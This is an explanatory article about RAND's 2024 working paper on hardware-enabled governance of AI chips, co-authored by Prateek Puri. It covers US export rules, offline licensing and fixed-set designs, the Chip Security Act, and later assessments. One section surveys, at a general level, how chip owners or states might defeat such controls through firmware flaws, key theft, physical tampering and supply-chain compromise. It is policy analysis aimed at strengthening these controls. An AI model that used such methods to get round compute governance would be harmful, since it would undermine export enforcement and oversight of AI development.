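# Prateek Puri and RAND's work on hardware-enabled governance of AI chips

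## Who is Prateek Puri, and what problem was the RAND paper written to solve?

Prateek Puri is an information scientist at RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation that studies public policy. He trained as a physicist and now works mainly on what artificial intelligence (AI) means for policymakers, from online misinformation to the governance of AI systems. In January 2024, he and six co-authors published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper about AI chips, the high-performance processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of these chips, chiefly to limit their military use by China. The paper is about a way to relax that restriction for some chips by building controls into the hardware.

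Puri earned his doctorate in experimental atomic, molecular and optical physics at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to RAND's staff page, *Prateek Puri*, he studied how laser-cooled atoms (atoms that lasers have slowed almost to a standstill) interact with molecules, aiming to make exotic chemical species and build quantum computers. He then became a senior data scientist at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, and built fraud detection models that flagged market manipulation. A biography from the prize foundation XPRIZE, *Dr. Prateek Puri*, adds that he handled petabytes of time-series data at FINRA and started projects to make models interpretable as well as accurate. He joined RAND in 2022. Neither biography lists chip design or hardware security among his fields.

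The working paper, WR-A3056-1, is dated 18 January 2024 and is 81 pages long. RAND's catalogue entry, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* reproduces, lists Gabriel Kulp first, followed by Daniel Gonzales and Everett Smith. After them come Lennart Heim, Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman, in that order.

A hardware-enabled governance mechanism (HEM) is a feature built into a chip or related hardware that limits, or reports on, how people use the chip. Apple applies a similar principle in the iPhone, which starts up only with system software Apple has digitally signed. Definitions vary a little. In its 2024 work on export policy, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reserves the term for mechanisms in the AI hardware of data centres. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*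 (2025), Kulp and his co-authors stress that the function must sit securely in the hardware, so that the owner cannot simply delete it. The RAND paper discusses two designs: offline licensing, in which a chip stops or slows down unless it regularly receives a new signed digital licence, and the fixed set, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a predetermined group of other chips.

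A RAND working paper is an early publication that RAND approves for circulation so researchers can share findings and gather informal comments. It may not have been formally edited or peer reviewed, so it carries less institutional weight than a finished RAND research report.

Puri is listed fifth of seven authors, which is little evidence of what he did. The first three names are out of alphabetical order, which suggests that Kulp, Gonzales and Smith had the larger roles. The other four (Heim, Puri, Vermeer, Winkelman) are in alphabetical order, so Puri's position among them may reflect only his surname. As an author, he contributed to the paper and shares responsibility for it, but the author list doesn't link him to any particular idea or chapter.

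### The export rules of 2022 and 2023

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on most commercial technology and gives each category of goods an export control classification number (ECCN). On 7 October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 for advanced AI chips and ECCN 4A090 for the computers that contain them.

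The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence to send either kind of item to China. The bureau would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. It cited national security and human rights, writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens.

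Under the 2022 definition, a chip was controlled only if it met thresholds for both processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, gives the speed threshold as 600 gigabytes per second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips at once, which must constantly pass results to one another. But a chip that met only one threshold was not controlled, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with much the same processing power and a connection of 400 gigabytes per second.

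The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October, BIS reported that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the covered chips. It dropped the connection test and added a measure of "performance density", or processing performance divided by chip area. BIS reasoned that buyers could otherwise assemble the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

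The revision also loosened some controls. BIS excluded chips that are below the main performance threshold and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres; the law firm Baker McKenzie gives certain high-end gaming chips as an example. For a middle tier of chips, BIS let companies exporting to China notify the agency and wait 25 days for a decision instead of applying for a full licence. It expected about 3,000 such notifications a year. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, attributes three aims to the controls. This loosening fits one of them, which is to limit the damage to American companies' revenue by letting them keep selling less advanced chips to China. The other two are to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and to keep it from finding or making substitutes.

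### How the rule measures a chip

The main yardstick since October 2023 is "total processing performance", or TPP. The regulation defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Since manufacturers' datasheets normally count both operations already, the practical version is simpler: take the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiply by the bit length.

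The A100, for example, is one of the chips that CSIS lists as restricted. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, 4 per cent above the threshold of 4,800. At 8 bits the rate doubles to 624 trillion, so the score is the same. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for data in which many of the values are zero and the chip can skip them, but these don't count under the regulation.

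A chip can also fall under 3A090 with a lower score if its performance density is high enough:

| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Three chips with a TPP of 1,600 each have the same combined score as one chip at the main threshold. Under the density test, each one falls in the top category if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less (1,600 ÷ 5.92), counting only the area made with modern, non-planar transistors.

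The formula and these thresholds have not changed since the RAND paper appeared. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online edition of the regulation, has the same figures as of 12 August 2026. BIS has, however, revised the list of destinations, added a paragraph on high-bandwidth memory, and required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled unless they have specified evidence to the contrary. Licensing policy has also changed, most visibly in January 2026, when BIS opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

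### Why performance is a poor guide to use

TPP is a property of the chip, so an A100 has the same TPP whether its buyer is forecasting the weather or simulating a warhead. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that as the regulation stood, a general-purpose processor (CPU) that passed the performance thresholds would need an export licence, even though BIS did not name CPUs among the chips it meant to cover.

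The formula also leaves out scale. In 2023 BIS was especially concerned about large "dual-use" AI models, which are general models with both civilian and military applications. Developers need a great many connected chips to train one. If a hospital buys eight A100s to analyse scans and a weapons laboratory buys ten thousand, every chip in both orders has a TPP of 4,992. The difference that matters to national security is the number of chips and the connections between them, and the formula includes neither.

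American law also contains "end-use" controls, which forbid exports for particular purposes. Their weakness is that they usually depend on what the exporter knows. When the Bureau of Industry and Security explained its 2022 restrictions on American help for Chinese chipmaking, it said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industries, makes it harder to tell which items are for a prohibited use. A buyer who is honest on the day of sale may also resell the chips or change plans a year later. By contrast, anyone with a datasheet can apply a performance threshold before the goods leave.

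That convenience hurts harmless customers and the companies that would have supplied them. BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule. In one, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, some of them Chinese, would take the business American companies had to give up. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls the United States imposes alone and wanted them to be as focused as possible.

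### The exemption BIS asked for

At the end of the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public a list of questions. The second begins "Developing technical solutions to exempt items otherwise classified under" ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090. The RAND paper's subtitle repeats that phrase, except that it spells out ECCN.

BIS wanted proposals for limiting a chip so that customers could not combine it with large numbers of others to train the models it worried about. It could then exempt chips with such a limit from the two classifications. In the agency's example, a manufacturer would build a product containing up to 256 AI chips, together with ordinary processors and network cards. The chips could exchange data at full speed inside the product, but in at least one direction across its boundary they would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second, one six-hundredth of the connection speed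 in the 2022 rule. To enforce the boundary, each device might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in a tamperproof part of the silicon. The owner could still train small or medium-sized models, but training a very large one across many of these products would require sending an enormous volume of data over slow connections.

Building a limit on use into the chip appeals to regulators because BIS could then write that limit into the control list alongside TPP. The limit would be useful only if it held after someone else had the chip, and BIS asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent. It also asked how long the designs would take to bring to market, what they would cost and whether anyone would want to buy the resulting chips. It invited other hardware-based ideas as well.

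Comments were originally due on 18 December 2023, but BIS extended the deadline to 17 January 2024 in a Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items; Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). RAND published the paper the next day. The timing and the borrowed subtitle leave little doubt that the seven authors were responding to BIS's question. Their fixed set closely resembles the agency's example, and offline licensing fits BIS's invitation for other hardware-based ideas.

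## How would the two proposed chip controls work, and has the United States adopted them?

As of 5 December 2026, the United States has adopted neither design. No export rule exempts a chip because it needs a renewable licence, or because it can exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported chips. That would add a condition to exports the government already allows, whereas the RAND paper was about relaxing a restriction.

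### Offline licensing, step by step

Offline licensing works much like a prepaid electricity meter. A chip's owner gets credit from a regulator, the chip uses up the credit as it runs, and when none is left, the chip stops until the owner loads more.

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, discusses the policy aims, likely threats and possible protections in broad terms. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) takes the idea from that paper and a CNAS report of the same month, and works out the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver quickly. This version needs only an update to the firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip's basic operation.

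The design depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The regulator signs each licence with a private key that it keeps secret, and every chip carries the matching public key in its firmware. The public key can check a signature but can't produce one, so an owner who extracts it from the chip still can't write a licence. The licence itself is a small signed file containing the identity number of one particular chip, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The chip then goes through these steps:

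1. At start-up, the chip confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, a valid signature and a sensible allowance. It also checks that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, which stops the owner from loading the same file twice.
3. It records the serial number in secure memory, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
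4. The meter falls with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.

Offline licensing doesn't require an internet connection. A company whose chips are cut off from outside networks could email the regulator a list of the chips' identity numbers and get licence files in return. It could also store several licences on each chip to avoid interruptions. Any unused credit on the meter disappears when the chip is switched off, which is a nuisance for honest owners.

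The regulator enforces its rules by refusing to sign licences. If inspectors find chips missing from a data centre, the regulator can stop issuing licences for them, and a smuggler would have to keep filing false applications to keep the chips running. Petrie would leave these decisions to a regulator rather than a chip manufacturer, which has a conflict of interest because refusing a customer is bad publicity.

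### What the meter counts

A meter could count operations instead of clock cycles. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, about three times the A100's rate on 16-bit numbers. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so at full speed the chip performs

10^15 × 2.6 × 10^6 = 2.6 × 10^21 operations.

A regulator could sign monthly licences for that amount and cap the size of a training run by limiting how many it gave one customer. Training a model with 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", would use about 3,900 licences, however the developer divided the work among chips.

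Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, they closely track hours of use, and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. But an idle chip uses up its licence as fast as a busy one, and chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed, the same 10^25 operations take about 9,600 chip-months.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use in just under eight days. Licences this short let a regulator react fast, because the chips stop within about a week once it stops signing new licences, unless the owner has saved some up.

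The chip has to record which licences it has used, in memory that the owner can't reset. Petrie suggests eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never restore, and warns that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse and 100 are free, eight-day licences would last a little over two years. For the chip to work for five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days.

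Petrie also describes a version that needs no such record. The chip generates a random number each time it starts up, and the regulator signs a reply to that request. An old reply would not match the new number. The drawback is that the chip needs a reply from the regulator every time it starts.

Nvidia's product documentation suggests that its H100 chip already has the most important security features for the design, though it doesn't specify how much secure memory is free. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. A version with stronger hardware protection would follow in two to four years. Nvidia set a partial commercial precedent in 2021 when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Petrie thought that was probably harder, because those chips had to detect what kind of work they were doing.

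### The fixed set

The fixed set limits how many chips can work together at full speed, not how long a chip runs. In BIS's example, the set has 256 chips and the connection out of the product carries 1 gigabyte per second.

This limit on connection speed would hinder the training of large models because developers split the work among many chips that must exchange data. In one common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different share of the training data. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the model so that all the copies stay identical. For a model with 100 billion adjustable values, stored at 2 bytes each, one set of corrections takes up 200 gigabytes. A connection of 600 gigabytes per second carries that in a third of a second. At 1 gigabyte per second it takes 200 seconds, and a run of 100,000 steps would spend about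 230 days sending corrections. Developers can reduce the delay by exchanging corrections less often, so the limit would make combining many products harder but not impossible.

A developer who stays inside one product avoids the slow connection but has only 256 chips. Take the same chip as before, at 40 per cent of its peak speed, and a training run of 10^25 operations:

| Chips | Operations per second | Time to finish |
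|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.02 × 10^17 | about 3 years |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^18 | about 29 days |

A model that took three years to train would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished. But training time depends heavily on chip speed, and a set of 256 chips ten times as fast would finish in under four months. As chips improved, BIS would have to keep reducing the permitted number or define the limit as the set's total processing power.

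The fixed set is less intrusive for the buyer, who has no licence to renew and no regulator to deal with after delivery. It is also less flexible, because a university that outgrows its 256 chips can't join them to a second set at full speed. A stolen set would still work normally. Offline licensing would eventually stop stolen chips from working, but every legitimate owner would depend on a government office to keep its data centre running.

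### The CNAS security module

Petrie drew on the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. It proposed a general-purpose component, whereas the RAND paper responded to a request for specific limits. Each AI chip would contain a security module that checks whether the chip has approved, up-to-date firmware and, if the rules require one, a valid operating licence. If the chip failed either check, the module would block it from working. The module could also produce signed reports about the chip for an outside party to verify.

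The operating licence is essentially offline licensing, and Petrie treats the two papers as describing the same mechanism. The module's main attraction is that governments could decide later how to use it. A regulator might begin with simple reports on chips and add licences if the risks grew. That flexibility may worry foreign buyers, because a chip's restrictions could change after they bought it.

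### From exemption to condition

In 2023, BIS asked about lifting an existing restriction from chips with a built-in limit. By the end of 2024, the idea had shifted towards future restrictions. That December, CNAS recommended that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt hardware with those features from new export restrictions. It also wanted the government to help pay for the research through bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).

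*Conditional export controls on AI chips*, a similar proposal in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, would keep all current controls and extend them only for less secure chips. Its options for enforcing the rules include fixed sets and slowed connections, and its options for detecting violations include location checks and usage meters.

The later proposals are easier to defend in Washington because they don't require anyone to agree to send China a chip that is now restricted. But they give manufacturers less reason to invest. Under the 2023 idea, a company that built the limit could have sold chips it was otherwise barred from selling, while the later proposals would protect it only from a restriction that the government might never impose.

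### The Chip Security Act

The control that has advanced furthest in Congress offers manufacturers no exemption. It is part of the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that someone could reliably verify whether they had been diverted.

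The definition of that mechanism broadly covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, and specifically includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department could therefore comply by having people visit data centres and count chips, without changing the chips. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that owners could move incriminating equipment before an expected visit. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the detailed rules, but the text Rehman quotes doesn't require it to.

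The most demanding option is location checking by "ping". A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A long delay does not prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network could also cause it. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

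The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

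Nvidia's own product supports Foster's account. In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool mandatory for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that its records feed into BIS audits. This is the closest industry practice has come to hardware-enabled governance, though Nvidia imposes it as a condition of doing business, and the tool is designed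 to report on chips and has no licence that can expire.

Congress also appears reluctant to let anyone switch chips off remotely. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft bill, apparently this one, that avoids any suggestion of mandatory "kill switches" and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. Offline licensing would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition, because it designs chips to stop working without a new licence.

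### Export policy in 2026

While Congress debated tracking, the executive branch loosened one restriction without requiring any new control inside the chip. Under a policy announced in January 2026, BIS reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, the H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. The policy relies on officials judging each sale, whereas the exemption BIS floated in 2023 would have allowed exports of powerful chips because of a limit in the hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, so the policy may now lead to few sales.

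Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. A location check can't detect this because the chips stay where they are allowed to be. BIS restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November. An overseas data centre now needs a US licence if it supplies companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Data centres already above that level have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

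Twelve million points equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s, so the new rule accounts for scale, which the single-chip performance formula leaves out. The fixed set was meant to limit scale through the product's wiring. BIS now limits it by adding up the computing power a data centre supplies, an approach that depends on the cloud company knowing who its customers really are.

The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. This has revived the complaint that export controls burden harmless customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, who said its vetted customers there now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would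 gladly promise to install Nvidia's tool if that helped it get approval. Conditional licensing is based on this kind of exchange, although the rule does not formally offer it.

### The Senate hearing and the defence bill

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee about the company's export compliance. He conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not knowingly diverted any chips.

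In testimony relevant to the design of controls, Huang described Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the Justice Department is investigating. Computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before setup, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to look in every box. Nvidia then stopped selling to the company. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

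A chip that is boxed up and switched off can't respond to a location check, so the authorities would need to limit how long a chip may go without responding. Under offline licensing, a boxed chip does no harm while it is off, and it needs a valid licence to run once someone switches it on. On this point, the RAND paper's proposal is stronger than the one before Congress, provided that smugglers can't defeat the licensing mechanism.

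Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, Faisal reports. One of those two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200's. The other would restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act's location requirement has a good chance of becoming law. As of 5 December, however, neither chamber had voted on the final text.

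## Could the controls resist tampering, and what could they not do?

If a buyer could disable the control on an exempted chip, the United States would in effect have approved the export of an unrestricted AI chip. The exemption BIS asked about in 2023 depends on how hard the controls are to defeat. So far the evidence on that comes mostly from expert analysis and experience with similar hardware. Ansari (2026) surveyed 20 possible controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that nobody had yet built the leading designs for on-chip meters and off-switches, or tested them against physical attack.

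According to the abstract that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Kulp and his six co-authors, including Puri, analysed the threats an HEM might face, then the routes an attacker might take, then the protections against each. One of their examples was Nvidia's H100, which has secret keys fused into the silicon and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. Nvidia designed those features so that cloud customers could safely share machines. In a passage that Ansari quotes, Kulp and his co-authors warned that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

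### Who might attack

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. CNAS notes that Google already uses hardware-enabled mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. As the chips' owner, Google wants that check to work. Under an export control, the suspected attacker is the owner, who has the chip in its own building and can tamper with it undisturbed.

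CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) ranks attackers partly by how much they fear being caught. The least dangerous are chip owners who would spend little on an attack and badly want to avoid discovery. Others would spend heavily but still need secrecy, and the most dangerous would spend heavily and not care who found out. Ansari instead ranks them by resources, from companies dodging fees or reporting rules, to well-funded groups in permissive countries, to states with specialised semiconductor laboratories.

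The two rankings don't always match. A large cloud company may have excellent engineers, but it also has contracts, executives and a supply of new chips to lose. A weapons laboratory with equally good engineers has much less to fear from an American regulator.

### Routes of attack and protections

A mistake in the firmware that enforces a control may let the chip's owner bypass it. Similar technology has a mixed security record. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors, while the equivalent part of the iPhone has largely resisted attack. Rohlf (2024), in a response to the RAND and CNAS papers, doubts that the iPhone is a good guide, because a state would invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone invests in unlocking a phone.

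Engineers usually protect the enforcing code by putting it in a small, separate component, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. They can also prove mathematically that the code behaves as intended. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Aidan O'Gara, Kulp and eight colleagues published in 2025, recommends such proofs for the most critical parts, since proving all of the code correct is probably not feasible.

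A thief with the regulator's private signing key could write a valid licence for any chip. O'Gara and his colleagues propose storing the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter. That stops an owner from substituting a different key, but it would also make a stolen key hard to replace. Requiring signatures from several governments would prevent a single theft from being enough, but Ansari found no prototype of such a system.

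Each chip also needs its own private key to prove its identity. Anyone who copied the key could make another device impersonate the chip and fool a location check.

An owner can open a chip and try to change its circuits or extract its secrets, and the laboratory equipment for this is getting cheaper. A sealed enclosure with sensors can detect the intrusion and erase a key that the chip needs to start up. Some commercial security modules already do this, but an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

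False alarms are another problem. If each enclosure wrongly detected an attack once in ten years, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day, and each might disable an expensive processor.

**Supply chain compromise.** If someone plants a hidden weakness during design, manufacture or packaging, every chip in the production run may have it. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Rohlf expects states to go after the source code and the computers of the engineers who write it. Open designs let outsiders look for planted weaknesses, and inspectors can cut open sample chips. But modern chips are so complex that a small addition is hard to find.

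### Why the cost matters

Given enough time and money, somebody will probably find a way to defeat any of these controls. What matters for policy is how much it costs to defeat thousands of them. Rohlf argues that the cost must at least rise in proportion to the number of chips. A simple formula shows why:

total cost = cost of developing the attack + (cost per chip × number of chips).

Suppose a software flaw costs $10 million to find and $10 to use on each chip. A physical attack costs only $2 million to develop, but each chip then needs $20,000 of laboratory work. (These figures are invented.)

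| Chips unlocked | Software flaw | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10.0 million | $4 million |
| 10,000 | $10.1 million | $202 million |

The physical attack is cheaper than exploiting the software flaw for 100 chips, but more expensive above about 400. At 10,000 chips, exploiting the flaw costs about $1,000 a chip, a small addition to the price of an advanced processor. The physical attack costs about $20,000 a chip, which might make smuggling or renting chips more attractive.

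A laboratory with ten workstations, each needing two days per chip, would take about five and a half years to unlock 10,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip has a working life of around three years, so many of the chips would be obsolete before the laboratory reached them.

A manufacturer can patch a software flaw, but the owner of an unlocked chip has good reason to refuse the update. Withholding new licences doesn't put pressure on the owner, because the chip no longer needs them. The manufacturer can fix the flaw only in chips it has yet to sell and in those whose owners still comply.

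The fixed set has an extra weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised chips could pass the combined results of each set's training between sets. For 40 sets of 256 chips (10,240 in all), the physical attack in the example would cost $2.8 million instead of about $207 million if altering one chip per set were enough. Offline licensing doesn't have this weakness, because an owner must defeat the licence on every chip.

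Physically modifying many devices is sometimes practical. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those factories were rearranging components, which is much easier than editing circuits inside a chip. A control on the circuit board would offer little protection against such an operation, because a factory worker could replace it. A manufacturer can make replacement harder by pairing components, so that a chip won't work with unpaired parts.

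### When a state has the chip

No known measure makes a chip impossible to alter, so designers aim for more modest protection. Tamper resistance makes an attack too expensive for some attackers. Tamper evidence leaves signs that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle, but it doesn't stop the attack.

A hostile state is the hardest opponent to defend against. It can buy many chips, destroy some for practice, and spend years working on them in specialised laboratories. It can also protect the people doing the work from prosecution and keep foreign inspectors out. RAND's researchers concluded that more research was needed before HEMs could remain secure in an adversary's possession. O'Gara and colleagues reached much the same conclusion a year later.

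Ansari argues that the controls don't need to be perfectly secure. Breaking them should cost companies and non-state groups more than obeying them. An attack by a state should leave evidence, an approach modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material.

That model works better for a treaty than for the exemption BIS had in mind. Seals are useless unless inspectors can check them, and while the IAEA inspects countries that have agreed to inspection, China has made no such agreement about the chips it imports. The United States could make inspections a condition of further sales or licences, but that would only put pressure on buyers who still wanted more chips.

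### What later assessments changed

The 2025 paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They compared designs and drew up research questions, but did not run experiments. The paper's ten authors include Kulp, who led the RAND paper, and Petrie, who designed the firmware version of offline licensing, so it builds on the earlier work more than it independently checks it.

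Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, did not work on the RAND paper. Ansari surveyed AI governance research published from 2022 to 2026, along with the relevant engineering literature, and rated each control on a four-point scale. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are one person's reading of published work, without an expert panel or laboratory tests, and may miss progress that companies have kept secret.

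| Control | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Location checks through software | Near-term |
| On-chip meters, off-switches and hardware-enforced licences | Requires research and development |
| Connection limits built into the chip | Speculative |

The ratings are unfavourable to the fixed set. The RAND authors treated it as one of two main options, but developers have since become much better at training models over slow connections. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable values across several continents, at ordinary internet speeds. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are small by current standards, and nobody knows whether the technique would work for the largest ones. Still, a limit of 1 gigabyte per second looks less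 of an obstacle than it did in 2023. Chips in large clusters also fail often, so the owner of a fixed set needs a secure way to add replacements.

Offline licensing does better because it doesn't depend on how the chips are connected. The RAND authors noted that the H100 already counts its operations and data transfers, and that engineers could adapt those counters to enforce a licence. Later work casts doubt on this shortcut. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset the counters, which exist for finding faults and measuring performance. Ansari accepts them for cooperative owners but calls them the weakest option against hostile ones.

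Petrie has since proposed a stronger design, with thousands of tiny security blocks spread across the chip, each able to disable an essential part of it. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add defences against attackers who infer a chip's secrets from its power use or disturb its voltage.

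The security standard also explains why estimates of the time needed differ so much. Petrie's estimate of six months was for a firmware update using existing features. For full implementation, Ansari relies on CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years of development, plus four years for the new chips to become widespread. Work that started in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. The United States and its allies can insist on such features because of their control over advanced chipmaking, which Ansari estimates they could lose by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

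### Chips outside the system

Even a perfect control would not affect chips that lack it. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to a TechInsights estimate that O'Gara and colleagues cite, and the number in use keeps growing. A firmware update could add some controls to existing chips, but only if the owners installed it. These controls would also offer weaker protection than those built into new hardware. Otherwise, regulators would have to wait for the old chips to wear out.

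This problem is more serious for a treaty than for an export exemption. A treaty to limit AI training would have to account for every powerful chip. Under an exemption, older chips would stay restricted, and smuggling them would still be illegal.

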